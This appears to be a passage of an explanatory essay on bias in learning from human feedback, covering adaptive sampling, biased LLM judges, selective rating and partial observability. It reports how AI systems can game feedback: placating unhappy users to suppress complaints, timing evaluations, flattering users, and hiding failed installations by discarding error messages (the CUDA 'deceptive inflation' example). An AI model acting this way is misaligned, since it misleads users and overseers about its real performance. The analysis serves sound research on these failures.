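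Half the time, the first rating of style 1 is positive. The chatbot then uses style 1 again, and the style's expected average for the session is 75 per cent. A quarter of the time, the first ratings of both styles are negative. The chatbot uses style 1 again because of the tie, and style 1's expected average is 25 per cent. In the remaining quarter, the first rating is negative for style 1 and positive for style 2, so the chatbot doesn't use style 1 again and its average stays at zero. Overall, style 1's expected average is 43.75 per cent, although it pleases users half the time.

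Nie, Tian and colleagues (2018), in *Why Adaptively Collected Data Have Negative Bias*, give the general formula for this example. If the styles please users with probabilities μ₁ and μ₂, the bias for style 1 is −½ μ₁(1 − μ₁)μ₂. The bias is negative because a style whose early ratings are too high gets more ratings, which bring its average back towards the true value, while a style whose early ratings are too low can stop being rated, so its average stays too low.

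The expected average of every option is provably at or below its true value if the selection rule meets two conditions. First, if the rule would pick an option with a given average, it would also pick it with a higher one, other things being equal. Second, when the rule does not pick an option, that option's past results do not affect which of the others it picks. With only two options, the first condition is enough. Several standard algorithms meet both conditions, including some that deliberately give little-tried options extra chances.

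This bias does not contradict the earlier result about likelihoods. The ratings in each session are MAR, and a Bayesian who started with a sensible prior would draw the right conclusion from them. The error comes from treating the session average as an unbiased estimate. In this example, if all sessions are alike, a developer can avoid the error by dividing the total number of positive ratings across sessions by the total number of ratings. The chatbot collects an average of 1.75 ratings of style 1 per session, of which 0.875 are positive, so this method gives 50 per cent, whereas averaging the session averages gives 43.75 per cent.

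The direction of the bias depends on the whole procedure, including when collection ends and which result gets reported. *Are sample means in multi-armed bandits positively or negatively biased?* (2019) shows that stopping when the average is high biases that average upwards. Suppose a chatbot asks for one rating, and asks for a second only if the first is not positive. If the true rate of positive ratings is 50 per cent, the expected average is 62.5 per cent. Reporting only the option that has done best has a similar effect. An AI that controls the timing of its own evaluation could therefore look better than it is, even if every rating is disclosed.

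### When the reward model is wrong

The result about adaptive questions assumes an adequate model of people's answers. If the model is inadequate, the choice of questions affects what the developer learns, even when every answer is truthful and the rule for choosing questions uses only the log.

Suppose people like a one-page reply much better than a one-paragraph or five-page reply, and like those two equally. Suppose also that the reward model is restricted to a straight-line relationship between length and reward, which doesn't fit these preferences. The model will learn that longer is better if the AI only has people compare one paragraph with one page, that shorter is better if they only compare one page with five, and that length makes no difference if they only compare one paragraph with five pages. Collecting more answers to the same question would only reduce the statistical uncertainty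 around that result. An AI could therefore steer what the reward model learns by choosing which replies people compare, even without any private knowledge.

Active learning can cause this by accident. When fitting a straight line, comparing the two extremes is most informative because it gives the best estimate of the slope. In *Characterizing the robustness of Bayesian adaptive experimental designs to active learning bias*, Sloman, Oppenheimer and colleagues (2022) tested the effect in simulations. When the model was correct, it learned faster from the most informative questions than from random ones, and reached the same accuracy with both. When they fitted a straight line to a curve, the chosen questions led to worse predictions than random ones. The harm came from asking an unrepresentative set of questions. The most informative sequence in these simulations did not depend on the answers,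 so a fixed list of the same questions would have done just as badly.

They then simulated a preference-learning experiment in which each question offered a choice between a gamble and no change. The learner assumed that people follow expected utility theory, which weights each outcome by its probability. The simulated people instead followed cumulative prospect theory, a more realistic account in which people distort probabilities and treat losses differently from gains. Adaptive questions again led to worse predictions than random ones. Larger mismatches between the model and the people generally led to more bias, though the relationship was looser than in the straight-line case. Setting the model to assume noisier choices reduced the bias, but a model set this way also learns less from each answer.

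According to *On Statistical Bias in Active Learning* (Farquhar, Gal and Rainforth, 2021), MacKay noted the bias in 1992 but dismissed it because he thought inference should depend only on the likelihood. Farquhar et al. reply that this argument assumes the model is correct.

Farquhar and colleagues also tested a correction that weights each answer according to how likely the system was to ask for it. With linear regression, which was too simple for the data, the weights improved predictions. With a small neural network that classified images, the weights removed the statistical bias but didn't improve the network and often made it slightly worse. This happened because the bias had been partly cancelling out the effect of overfitting. Active learning picks unusually hard examples, which makes a model's error look larger than it is, while overfitting makes the error on the training data look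 too small. The researchers therefore recommend the correction mainly when there is little overfitting, or when the aim is to evaluate a finished model. Their network had about 80,000 parameters, so the result is only a rough guide to how the correction would affect a modern reward model.

Later work suggests that a representative set of questions is not always the best one. Tang, Sloman and Kaski (2025), in *Representative, Informative, and De-Amplifying*, split a model's error into two parts: the error of the best version of the model, and the distance between that version and the one it actually learned. Write these as b and e. The total squared error is

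(b + e)² = b² + e² + 2be

averaged over the cases that matter. The last term is negative when the two errors point in opposite directions. They designed a method that favours questions likely to produce such offsetting errors. It gave the best predictions in three simulated tasks, and in two of those tasks its questions were the least representative of any method's. The tasks involved curve fitting, locating the source of a signal and drug concentrations, so the method's value for human preferences is still an open question.

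A more flexible reward model addresses the cause directly. In a simulated human–robot system, *Simultaneous Forward and Inverse Human-in-the-Loop Optimization* (2026) found that a linear reward model stopped improving while its error on preferences was still above 10 per cent, but a flexible one kept improving with the same method of choosing questions. Active learning can also work well on real language data. *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (2026) trained reward models on Anthropic's comparisons of chatbot replies, in batches of 50. Models trained with its new selection method consistently predicted people's choices better than those trained with the older methods it tested.

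The risk is greater when another AI supplies the answers, because its errors may cancel out in one set of questions but not in another. Suppose an AI judge picks the longer reply 10 percentage points too often in coding and 10 points too rarely in conversation. If half the comparisons come from each, the errors cancel out for a reward model with a single setting for length. If active learning draws 80 per cent of the comparisons from coding, the judge picks the longer reply 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 10 = 6 points too often overall.

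Du, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Design for Active Preference Learning with Biased LLM Judges*, analyse this problem and run experiments on data from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare chatbots. They used 17 AI judges and measured how far the policy implied by each learned reward model fell short of one based on human preferences. The shortfall was 8.9 thousandths before any new feedback. Adding randomly chosen comparisons cut it to 4.9, but adding the comparisons whose outcomes were most uncertain raised it to 13.4. Their method, which avoids comparisons where the judge's bias is hard to tell apart from human preferences, cut it to 2.0. The methods differed much less in how accurately they predicted people's actual choices, from 57.1 per cent for the uncertainty-based method to 58.3 per cent for theirs.

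## When the AI affects who gives feedback

Most people who use a chatbot never rate its replies, so a developer who trains on volunteered ratings learns from a small minority of users. How satisfied users are affects whether they leave a rating. A user who gets a good answer may close the window without rating it, while one who gets a bad answer may click thumbs-down in annoyance or just leave. The AI can change these reactions. For example, a warm apology may stop an annoyed user from complaining, even if the AI hasn't fixed the problem.

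The response ratio measures this kind of selection. It is the rate at which dissatisfied people give feedback divided by the rate at which satisfied people do. A ratio of 1 means that satisfaction has no effect on who responds.

### A model that placates unhappy users

Suppose a chatbot has 10,000 conversations and 60 per cent of them satisfy the user. Satisfied users leave a rating 4 per cent of the time and dissatisfied users 8 per cent. The developer then releases a new model that satisfies no more people but is better at soothing dissatisfied users, so only 2 per cent of them leave a rating.

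| | Old model | New model |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfied users | 6,000 | 6,000 |
| Dissatisfied users | 4,000 | 4,000 |
| Thumbs up | 240 | 240 |
| Thumbs down | 320 | 80 |
| Response ratio | 2 | 0.5 |
| Approval (thumbs up as a share of ratings) | 43% | 75% |

Approval rises by 32 percentage points although satisfaction has not changed. The general relationship is simplest in odds:

approval odds = satisfaction odds / response ratio

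The odds of satisfaction are 60 to 40, or 1.5. Dividing them by 2 gives odds of 0.75, a satisfaction rate of 43 per cent, and dividing them by 0.5 gives odds of 3, a rate of 75 per cent.

A live test would favour the new model. OpenAI has described testing candidate models on a small number of users and comparing aggregate thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback, along with side-by-side preferences and usage patterns. Training on the ratings would favour it too. If a reward model predicts the log-odds of a thumbs-up among rated replies, the placating style scores ln 3 − ln 0.75 = ln 4, or about 1.4, higher than the old one. With the response ratio still at 2, a model would have to satisfy 86 per cent of users to get the same increase. Placating people therefore raises the reward as much as satisfying another 26 users in every 100 would, and may well be easier.

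One clue is that the number of thumbs up stays at 240. If satisfaction had risen to 86 per cent and rating habits had stayed the same, the developer would have seen about 343 thumbs up and 114 thumbs down. But satisfaction of 86 per cent would also produce 240 thumbs up and 80 thumbs down if everyone had become 30 per cent less likely to leave a rating, perhaps because the buttons were no longer a novelty. The developer would need to hear from some of the users who left no rating to tell these explanations apart.

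### How developers count silence

Approval leaves out everyone who did not rate. A developer could instead count thumbs up per conversation, which would be 2.4 per cent for both models, so placating unhappy users would not raise the score. But this measure also rises when satisfied users become more willing to click.

Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, trained models on a measure like this at Meta. Users of the company's chatbot can press and hold on a reply to add a heart, and about one reply in a thousand gets one. The researchers trained a reward model to predict hearts, treating replies without a heart as negative examples. They trained three versions of a Llama model, giving this prediction a weight of 0, 0.1 or 0.3 and keeping the weights for helpfulness and safety fixed. In a live test with at least a million prompts per version, hearts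 rose by 9.7 per cent at a weight of 0.1 and 28 per cent at 0.3. Average helpfulness, as scored by a reward model trained on expert annotators' comparisons, fell by 4 and 16 per cent respectively.

Users often leave a heart when they finish a conversation, and messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as the average message to get one. The share of replies containing "bye" rose from 0.72 per cent to 2.8 per cent in the most heavily trained version, which sometimes said goodbye turn after turn to a user typing gibberish. Both trained versions also asked about half as many follow-up questions.

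The goodbyes probably explain little of the increase. If each one doubles the chance of a heart, the extra goodbyes would raise the total number of hearts by only about 2 per cent. The most visible change was a more cheerful tone, with more exclamation marks. Cheerful replies may please people more, or they may make equally pleased people more likely to tap a heart, and the live test could not separate the two.

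Hearts seem to carry some information about satisfaction. Users who gave hearts to a 10 percentage point higher share of replies on the first day had 8 per cent higher odds of still being active in the second week. The reward model's scores also correlated at 0.95 with actual changes in the rate of hearts across ten versions of the chatbot. This shows that the model can predict reactions, but it would predict them equally well whether a version got more hearts by giving better answers or by prompting more people to react.

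### Reweighting ratings by topic

*Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback* tries to recover satisfaction from ratings alone. Its basic method sorts conversations into topics automatically, then applies the correction from the earlier MAR example, weighting each topic's approval by its share of all conversations. It relies on the assumption that

P(R | Y, c) = P(R | c)

where R is whether the user leaves a rating, Y is whether the user is satisfied and c is the topic. Within a topic, in other words, satisfied and dissatisfied users are equally likely to leave a rating.

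Just before introducing this assumption, the paper states that dissatisfied users leave ratings more often. Both statements can be true. Suppose half of 10,000 conversations are about coding, where 80 per cent of users are satisfied and everyone rates 4 per cent of the time. The other half are about travel, where 40 per cent are satisfied and everyone rates 8 per cent of the time. Overall, 7 per cent of dissatisfied users and 5.3 per cent of satisfied users leave a rating, but only because travel users rate more often and are more often dissatisfied. Approval among the ratings is 53 per cent, and reweighting by topic gives the correct 60 per cent.

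The paper's explanation of why people leave ratings fits the assumption less well. It suggests that users mostly leave them because something delighted them or, far more often, because something broke. These reasons would apply within a topic as well as between topics. In the paper's later example of password resets, frustrated users may be more willing to respond than satisfied ones. Using finer topics would not remove this difference, since two people can make the same request and get answers of different quality.

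The paper therefore also tests versions that let satisfied and dissatisfied users respond at different rates. These versions need only the weaker condition that, among users with the same topic and satisfaction, nothing else about the quality of the conversation affects who responds.

For the tests, the researchers took 20,000 chatbot replies from UltraFeedback, a public data set in which GPT-4 had scored every reply, and counted scores of 7 or more out of 10 as satisfactory. The clustering sorted just over half the replies into 18 topics, and the researchers discarded the rest. In each topic, simulated users who were satisfied responded between 2 and 12 per cent of the time, and dissatisfied users responded between one and ten times as often.

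| Estimate of satisfaction | Result | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| True value | 62% | |
| Raw approval | 26% | |
| Reweighting by topic | 36% | 33–40% |
| Two response rates, the same in every topic | 85% | 83–86% |
| Two response rates per topic, vague priors | 30% | 14–53% |
| Two response rates per topic, informed priors | 55% | 38–72% |

The estimate reweighted by topic was still 26 points from the true value, and its interval was too narrow to reflect this error. Over 50 repetitions of the simulation, that interval never contained the true value, while the interval from the version with informed priors always did. Yet the two versions scored almost the same on a standard check of how well each model predicted the recorded feedback. A developer who checks a reward model only against more ratings from the same users could be misled in the same way.

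The informed priors supply information that the ratings cannot, putting satisfied users' response rate at around 7 per cent and the response ratio at around 2.5, with wide margins on either side. These guesses suited the test because the simulated response rates averaged 7 per cent and the response ratios had a median of about 3.2. In another run, in which satisfied and dissatisfied users responded equally often within each topic, the informed version was off by 12.5 points and simple reweighting by less than one.

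The paper recommends setting these priors once and keeping them for later versions of the model as long as the rating buttons stay the same, on the grounds that they describe the feedback channel and not the system. A placating model breaks this assumption because its behaviour is part of the feedback channel. In the 10,000-conversation example, a developer who had correctly learned that the old model's response ratio was 2 would multiply the new model's approval odds of 3 by 2 and get odds of 6, or 86 per cent satisfaction, when the true figure is still 60 per cent.

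Resetting the priors for every new model would not solve the problem if the developer used the paper's shortcut, which assumes that about half of users are satisfied. The shortcut sets satisfied users' response rate to twice the rate of thumbs up per conversation, and the response ratio to the number of thumbs down divided by the number of thumbs up. For the new model, 2.4 per cent of conversations got a thumbs-up, so the shortcut gives a response rate of 4.8 per cent, which implies that half of users are satisfied. The same calculation returns 50 per cent for any set of ratings. Wide priors and differences between topics can move the final estimate away from that figure, but it still starts from an assumption about satisfaction, which is what the developer wanted to measure.

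### Separating preference from willingness to act

Wang and colleagues propose a method called ImplicitRM for learning from copied replies. It builds on their model of a copy as liking multiplied by willingness to act. This gives four groups, and only the group with both liking and willingness to act produces a copy. The last two columns below show the size of each group under two made-up sets of assumptions, if liking and willingness to act are independent.

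| Group | Liked it | Acts | Copy | 60% like, 50% act | 50% like, 60% act |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive and active | Yes | Yes | Yes | 30% | 30% |
| Negative and active | No | Yes | No | 20% | 30% |
| Positive and passive | Yes | No | No | 30% | 20% |
| Negative and passive | No | No | No | 20% | 20% |

ImplicitRM trains two small networks on top of a frozen language model. One estimates the probability p that a user likes a given reply, and the other estimates the probability t that the user acts. When nobody copies a reply, the method calculates the chance that the user liked it anyway:

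P(liked | no copy) = p(1 − t) / (1 − pt)

With p = 0.6 and t = 0.5, this is 0.3 / 0.7, or 43 per cent. The reward model then trains on the reply as 43 per cent liked, whereas a cruder method would count it as disliked. The method repeatedly updates both networks and recalculates these probabilities during training.

Wang and colleagues prove that the method is unbiased if the estimated group probabilities equal the true ones. The theorem is correct, but its condition assumes that the hard part is already solved. To know the true group probabilities, a developer would have to know how likely each user was to have liked each reply, given whether they copied it.

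The copies cannot provide this. Another of the paper's proofs assumes that liking and acting are independent given the features of the prompt and reply. The chance of a copy is then exactly p × t, and the data determine only this product. A copy rate of 30 per cent is compatible with any p from 30 to 100 per cent. The last two columns of the table fit the data equally well, but the chance that a user liked an uncopied reply is 43 per cent in the first of them and 29 per cent in the second. Even unlimited data would not help the developer choose between them. The training objectives for the two networks are also symmetric, so they do not determine which network represents preference and which represents action.

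Separating the two requires outside information, such as explicit ratings from a random sample of users. Restricting how p or t can vary from one reply to another may also work, but then the answer depends on whether the restriction is true.

The experiments used three data sets with explicit labels: HelpSteer, UltraFeedback and PKU-SafeRLHF, which covers the safety of replies. The researchers split the replies in each data set into liked and disliked at the median score. In the simulation, users always copied replies they liked and copied replies they disliked half the time. The researchers then hid some copies at random to control what share of the liked replies had a recorded copy.

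This design conflicts with the independence assumption, since action depends directly on preference. It also leaves out most of the selection problem that motivated the method. Users never copy replies they dislike, however active they are, and they are equally likely to copy any reply they like, whether it is a factual answer or conversation. The copy rate in the simulation is therefore proportional to the share of people who like a reply. Given enough data, even a model that treats every uncopied reply as disliked should rank replies correctly, and its only error should be to underestimate each reply's share of likes by the same factor.

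ImplicitRM did well in these tests. The researchers measured R², the share of the variation in the true labels that a model explains.

| | Silence counted as dislike | Best other method | ImplicitRM |
|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer | 0.12 | 0.28 | 0.31 |
| UltraFeedback | 0.15 | 0.48 | 0.52 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 0.55 | 0.75 | 0.79 |

The researchers also used the reward models to train a small language model, Qwen2.5-7B. On HarmBench, a test of harmful requests, its safety score was 93 per cent with ImplicitRM and 84 per cent with the reward model that counted silence as dislike.

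The method may work because some replies in these data sets are almost certain to please. If the chance of acting is the same for all liked replies, the copy rate for those near-certain ones gives that chance. An AI could easily break this pattern. For example, a chatbot that puts its text in a box, ready to paste, may get more copies even if people like its replies no better than before. You could not tell from the copies alone whether p or t had risen.

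A similar ambiguity affects the side-by-side comparisons that ChatGPT sometimes shows its users. Cai and Li (2025), in *Users as Annotators*, give the chance that a user picks model A over model B as

P(A chosen) = 1/2 + η(μ − 1/2)

where μ is the chance that a fully attentive user prefers A, and η is the user's attentiveness, from 0 for random clicking to 1 for full care. If μ is 0.6 and users are fully attentive, they choose A 60 per cent of the time. If μ is 1 and attentiveness is only 0.2, they also choose A 60 per cent of the time.

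Cai and Li suggest having engineers or language experts label a few tens of comparisons to estimate μ. The developer can then infer each user's attentiveness and train only on labels from attentive users. Their main analysis assumes that μ is the same for everyone. If it isn't, someone who carefully reads both replies but likes the two models equally will look like someone who clicks at random, and the filter will discard their labels. The developer would then be selecting respondents by their preferences, even if the AI had no effect on who responded.

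### Ratings of Claude

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, analysed a large set of real ratings of Anthropic's Claude for "disempowerment potential", meaning that a conversation could lead a user to form distorted beliefs, hand over moral judgements to the AI, or let it make decisions that ought to reflect the user's own values. In one pattern, the AI confirmed a user's elaborate theory of persecution. In another, it wrote complete romantic messages that the user appeared to send word for word.

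An automated classifier examined 563,612 conversations that users had rated between October 2024 and November 2025. Of the ratings, 79.8 per cent were thumbs up. For all three types of disempowerment potential, conversations with moderate or severe potential had higher approval than this average, and patterns were consistent across subject areas.

They also looked for signs that the harm had actually happened. Approval was above average when users appeared to have adopted false beliefs, but well below average when they had acted on the AI's advice or judgements in ways that didn't reflect their own values. Users in those latter conversations often expressed regret. People who come to believe something false may not notice, so a developer would get no warning from their ratings.

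The higher approval could mean that people like these conversations more. But the AI's agreement could also have discouraged dissatisfied users from leaving a rating, as in the 10,000-conversation example, or changed how users judged the conversation. Experiments on flattery can test this last possibility more directly. Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that they have no data on how the same users would have rated replies without disempowerment potential. Each rating also applied to a whole conversation, so it doesn't show which reply the user liked. Because the data contain only rated conversations, they can't show whether users in flagged conversations were more or less likely to leave a rating.

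The same problem affects the trend over time. Approval rose from 72.8 per cent in December 2024 to 83.7 per cent in October 2025, which nearly doubled the odds of approval, from 2.7 to 5.1. The odds of satisfaction may have nearly doubled, the response ratio may have nearly halved, or both may have changed by less. The researchers sampled about 43,000 ratings from almost every month, so the number of ratings in the sample doesn't measure how willing people were to give them.

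Disempowerment potential also became more common in the rated conversations, particularly after May 2025. Sharma and colleagues suggest that who gives feedback may have changed. As models become more capable, fewer people have a basic failure to complain about, so conversations with disempowerment potential could make up a larger share of the ratings even if they are no more common in general use. Software development became a smaller part of the sample, but disempowerment potential also increased within the six subject areas where it was most common, so the changing mix of subjects cannot be the whole explanation. The researchers add that new models may affect who uses Claude, who rates it and how people behave with it, and they do not attribute the increase to any one cause.

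The high overall approval suggests that complaints do not dominate feedback everywhere. If Claude's dissatisfied users were 2.5 times as likely to leave a rating as its satisfied ones, approval of 79.8 per cent would imply that about 91 per cent of users were satisfied. If dissatisfied users were half as likely to leave a rating, about 66 per cent of users would be satisfied. A response ratio from one product may therefore be a poor guide to the ratio in another.

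Sharma and colleagues then tested whether a preference model, their term for a reward model, would encourage disempowering responses. They wrote 360 artificial prompts designed to invite such responses and generated 32 responses to each with Claude Sonnet 4.5. Claude Opus 4.5 judged which responses were disempowering. The researchers then took larger and larger sets of responses to each prompt and picked the one in each set that a standard preference model scored highest, which imitates stronger and stronger training.

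This selection did not substantially change the rate of disempowering responses. The preference model sometimes scored a disempowering response above an available alternative, but it had no strong tendency either way. The researchers found the judge noisy, and the prompts did not represent ordinary use, but the result still gives some reason to doubt that the higher approval in the thumbs data would carry over directly into training. The preference model compares responses to the same prompt, whereas the thumbs data compare conversations from different people, who may differ in what they ask for and how readily they leave a rating.

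## When evaluators see only part of what the AI did

Getting a rating from every user would remove the problems caused by silence, but evaluators can still judge only what they see. A coding agent may run hundreds of commands and then show the user a short summary. Even a user with the full log may only have time to read part of it. Because the AI affects what goes into the summary and the log, it can get better ratings by changing the record of its work instead of the work itself. The recorded answer may then differ from the target answer, which is the one the evaluator would give after seeing everything, even though no judgement is missing.

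Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, work out what standard RLHF learns from such evaluators.

### How the work looks to the evaluator

In their model, an AI's work on a task is a history s, a sequence of states such as "drivers installed" or "second installation failed". Each state has a reward, and the return G(s) is the sum of these rewards. The AI sees the states, but the evaluator sees only an observation o, such as a log. The evaluator forms a belief B(s | o), which assigns a probability to each history that could have produced the log, and values the log at the average return under that belief. When the evaluator compares two logs, these averages replace the rewards in the Bradley-Terry formula.

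Standard RLHF makes no allowance for any of this and treats each choice as a comparison of two complete histories. If a given history always produces the same log, what it learns is

G_obs(s) = Σ B(s′ | o(s)) × G(s′), summed over all histories s′

J is a policy's average true return, and J_obs is its average apparent return, meaning the return as it looks to the evaluator. With unlimited comparisons, RLHF favours the policy with the highest J_obs, even if another policy has a higher J. Direct preference optimisation, which trains on comparisons without a separate reward model, has the same problem.

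The two averages would be equal if the evaluator knew exactly how the AI behaves and reasoned perfectly about it, which Lang and colleagues consider unrealistic. Training also changes the AI's behaviour, so an evaluator's understanding of what a quiet log usually means could soon be out of date.

### Deceptive inflation and overjustification

The overestimation error of a history, E⁺, is the amount by which its apparent return exceeds its true return, or zero if it doesn't. The underestimation error, E⁻, is the same thing in the other direction. Averaging each over the histories that a policy produces gives Ē⁺ and Ē⁻. Lang and colleagues use these to define two failures, each relative to a reference policy:

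- deceptive inflation: the policy has a higher Ē⁺ and a higher apparent return than the reference;
- overjustification: the policy has a lower Ē⁻ but also a lower true return than the reference.

A policy that learned to suppress error messages through trial and error would count as deceptive inflation, even if it had no intention to deceive. Overjustification is less intuitive, because the evaluator ends up better informed. Lang and colleagues compare it to a doctoral student who spends a whole weekly meeting proving how much work they did, leaving no time to discuss what to do next.

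Their Theorem 4.5 assumes that observations are deterministic, meaning that each history always produces the same observation. Under this assumption, if a policy π* maximizes true return but not apparent return, and a policy π_obs maximizes apparent return but not true return, then π_obs must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both relative to π*.

The proof is short. For every history, E⁺ − E⁻ = G_obs − G, so for every policy

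Ē⁺ − Ē⁻ = J_obs − J

Compared with π*, π_obs has a higher J_obs and a lower J, so the right-hand side is larger for π_obs. The left-hand side must be larger too, which means that

[Ē⁺(π_obs) − Ē⁺(π*)] + [Ē⁻(π*) − Ē⁻(π_obs)] > 0

At least one bracket must be positive. If the first is positive, the policy causes more overestimation and looks better, which is deceptive inflation. If the second is positive, the policy causes less underestimation and is truly worse, which is overjustification. The proof assumes deterministic observations only to establish that RLHF maximises J_obs.

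*Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games* (2026) makes the same point by noting that a worse policy can look best only if errors in its favour outweigh what it loses in true return. But an error in a policy's favour does not always indicate harm. Lang and colleagues construct one case in which evaluators overrate the policy that RLHF selects, though it is still the best available, and another in which they underrate the selected policy, though a different one would be better.

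### Hiding a failed installation

Their main example is an AI that installs graphics drivers and can then try to install CUDA, Nvidia's software for running general computations on its chips. Installing the drivers is worth 1 to the user. A successful CUDA installation adds 10 and a failed one subtracts 5. The AI can also run the CUDA installation with an extra instruction that discards error messages. If it does this and the installation fails, the user loses a further r, because they dislike having failures hidden from them.

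A successful installation produces the same message either way. A hidden failure leaves a log that shows only the drivers, as if the AI had stopped after installing them. Let h be the evaluator's suspicion, the probability they give to a hidden failure when they see this log. The evaluator then values this log at 1 − h(5 + r).

Suppose CUDA installs successfully half the time, r is 1 and h is 50 per cent.

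| After installing the drivers | True average return | Apparent average return |
|---|---|---|
| Stop | 1 | −2 |
| Try CUDA and log any error | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Try CUDA and hide any error | 3 | 4.5 |

A hidden failure has a true return of −5, but the evaluator values it at −2, halfway between −5 and the 1 they would give if they knew that the AI had stopped. A visible failure has a true return of −4, and the evaluator values it correctly. Since half the attempts fail, hiding errors raises the apparent average by 1 but lowers the true average by 0.5. RLHF optimizes the apparent average, so it selects hiding errors, a behavior called deceptive inflation.

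Hiding stops paying when the evaluator is suspicious enough. A hidden failure looks better than a visible one as long as 1 − h(5 + r) > −4, or

h < 5 / (5 + r)

For RLHF not to select concealment at r = 1, the evaluator would have to be more than 83 per cent sure that a quiet log meant a hidden failure. The chance of success does not appear in the formula because the two policies differ only when the installation fails. A higher r, meaning that the user minds concealment more, lowers the threshold to 50 per cent at r = 5 and 20 per cent at r = 20. But the penalty affects feedback only when evaluators suspect a hidden failure, so if they never do, no penalty is large enough to stop RLHF from selecting concealment.

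Suspicion can also make RLHF select the wrong behaviour. When the chance of success is below one in three, the AI should stop after installing the drivers. Suppose the chance is 10 per cent, r is still 1 and the evaluator is 90 per cent suspicious. Stopping has a true return of 1 but an apparent return of −4.4. For trying CUDA openly, the true and apparent average returns are both −2.5. In this example of overjustification, RLHF selects the open attempt, which will usually fail, because it shows that the AI is not hiding anything. If suspicion were below 83 per cent, RLHF would select the hidden attempt instead. No level of suspicion makes RLHF select stopping, since a hidden attempt produces either the same log as stopping or a visible success.

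In a second example, the AI installs Python and can then try to add NumPy, a package for numerical work. This time, success produces no message by default, while failure is visible. The AI can turn on detailed messages, but the user would rather not read them. Compared with stopping after Python, success without detailed messages is worth 5, success with them is worth 4, and failure is worth −1. If success and failure are equally likely, the best policy is to try installing NumPy without detailed messages, which is worth 2 on average.

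RLHF never selects that policy. If the evaluator is 90 per cent confident that a quiet log means success, doing nothing looks worth 4.5, and the AI learns to do nothing. If they are only 10 per cent confident, doing nothing looks worth 0.5, and the AI learns to install NumPy with detailed messages, which is worth 1.5. The learned policy changes at 30 per cent confidence. The quiet attempt scores lower than the learned policy in both cases because its successes look the same as doing nothing, while its failures are visible.

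Teaching evaluators to answer differently doesn't always solve the problem. In a small counterexample from Lang and colleagues, no answers from the evaluators would make RLHF favor the best action. That action and a worse one lead to outcomes that look identical, except that the best action occasionally causes a visible accident. If the reward model learns to value the shared appearance above the accident, RLHF selects the worse action, which never causes one. If it learns the opposite, RLHF selects a third action that causes the accident every time.

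### What unlimited feedback leaves open

A developer who knew the evaluators' beliefs could build them into the reward model and look for returns that would lead people with those beliefs to make the recorded choices. Lang and colleagues' Theorem 5.2 describes what the developer could then learn from unlimited data.

G lists the return of each history. B is a matrix with one row for each observation, containing the probabilities the evaluator assigns to the histories that could have produced it. The product B·G gives the apparent value of each observation, and the evaluator's choices depend only on these values. Any change to the returns that averages to zero under each row's probabilities therefore leaves all the choices unchanged. The set of these changes is called the kernel of B.

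Not every change in the kernel is possible, because histories share states. Changing the reward for "drivers installed" changes the return of every history that includes it. Let Γ be the matrix that turns rewards for states into returns for histories. Its image, im Γ, is the set of returns that some choice of rewards can produce. The theorem states that another list of returns G̃ fits the choices exactly as well as G if and only if

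G̃ = G + G′ + c, with G′ in both ker B and im Γ

The constant c does not change which policy is best, because it is the same for every history. Lang and colleagues call the intersection of ker B and im Γ the ambiguity.

In the CUDA example, a successful installation produces the same message whether or not the AI was set to hide errors, and both histories have a return of 11. If the evaluator considers them equally likely, returns of 12 for a success in hiding mode and 10 for an open success also average 11, so they fit every choice the evaluator makes as well as the true returns do. With even odds of success and r = 1, these alternative returns would make hiding worth 3.5 on average and an open attempt worth 3, when the true figures are 3 and 3.5. The developer could therefore reward concealment despite having a perfect model of the evaluator.

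In the NumPy example, the developer can resolve the ambiguity. The evaluator can't tell a quiet success from stopping after installing Python, but the developer can infer the value of stopping from evaluations of other logs. Some give the value of installing Python and then failing to install NumPy, and others give the value of a failed NumPy installation alone. Subtracting the second value from the first leaves the value of installing Python alone. The developer can then use the evaluator's known belief to work out the value of a quiet success. If the evaluator values a quiet log at 4.5 more than stopping and is 90 per cent confident that it means success, a quiet success must be worth 4.5 / 0.9 = 5 more than stopping.

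Missing-data problems often have the same structure. Many sets of returns fit the same choices here because the feedback reveals only a weighted average over histories that look alike, just as many satisfaction rates can fit the same counts of thumbs up and thumbs down. More data of the same kind would not help in either case. Knowing the response rates would be enough to recover satisfaction in the ratings problem, but in the CUDA problem the developer already knows the evaluator's beliefs and still can't recover the returns.

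An outside assumption can help. A developer who was sure that concealment never adds value could reject the returns of 12 and 10. They would still not know exactly how much an open success was worth, which could matter when deciding whether to attempt a risky installation. Without such assumptions, modelling the evaluator can lead to worse policies than ignoring the problem would. Lang and colleagues give an example in which this happens with some of the returns that fit the feedback.

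### Modelling what the evaluator saw

Lang and colleagues tested the idea with a simulated evaluator. They trained one reward model in the standard way and another that took the evaluator's beliefs into account, using the exact probabilities that the evaluator would choose each history in 28 pairs. They then calculated the best policy under each.

| Task and chance of success | Belief on seeing a quiet log | Best action | Standard RLHF | Beliefs modelled |
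|---|---|---|---|---|
| CUDA, 50% | 50% hidden failure | Try openly | Try, hiding errors | Try, hiding errors |
| CUDA, 10% | 90% hidden failure | Stop | Try openly | Stop |
| NumPy, 50% | 90% quiet success | Try quietly | Stop | Try quietly |
| NumPy, 50% | 10% quiet success | Try quietly | Try with detailed messages | Try quietly |

Modelling the evaluators' beliefs fixed three of the four cases, and the result was the same in all ten training runs of each. The ambiguity explains the failure in the first row. The second row has the ambiguity too, and Lang and colleagues attribute its success to luck, so the theory guarantees only the two NumPy results.

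Real developers will know evaluators' beliefs only roughly. Lang and colleagues prove that this need not be fatal. If there is no ambiguity, and the error in the assumed belief matrix is at most some sufficiently small ρ, then

size of the error in G ≤ ρ × size of G × Q

where Q depends on the true belief matrix and the possible returns. The error in the returns therefore shrinks in proportion to the error in the beliefs. But Q can be large when the matrix is close to having an ambiguity. Suppose the developer understates the evaluator's confidence in a quiet NumPy success by five percentage points. If the true confidence is 90 per cent, the developer calculates 4.5 / 0.85 and values a quiet success at 5.3 instead of 5. If it is 10 per cent, they calculate 0.5 / 0.05 and get 10, twice the true value.

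Writing down the evaluators' beliefs is probably the bigger obstacle. These beliefs differ from person to person, and nobody has a probability in mind for every possible history of a large software project. Lang and colleagues suggest modelling what people expect about a few features that matter to them, such as whether the program works.

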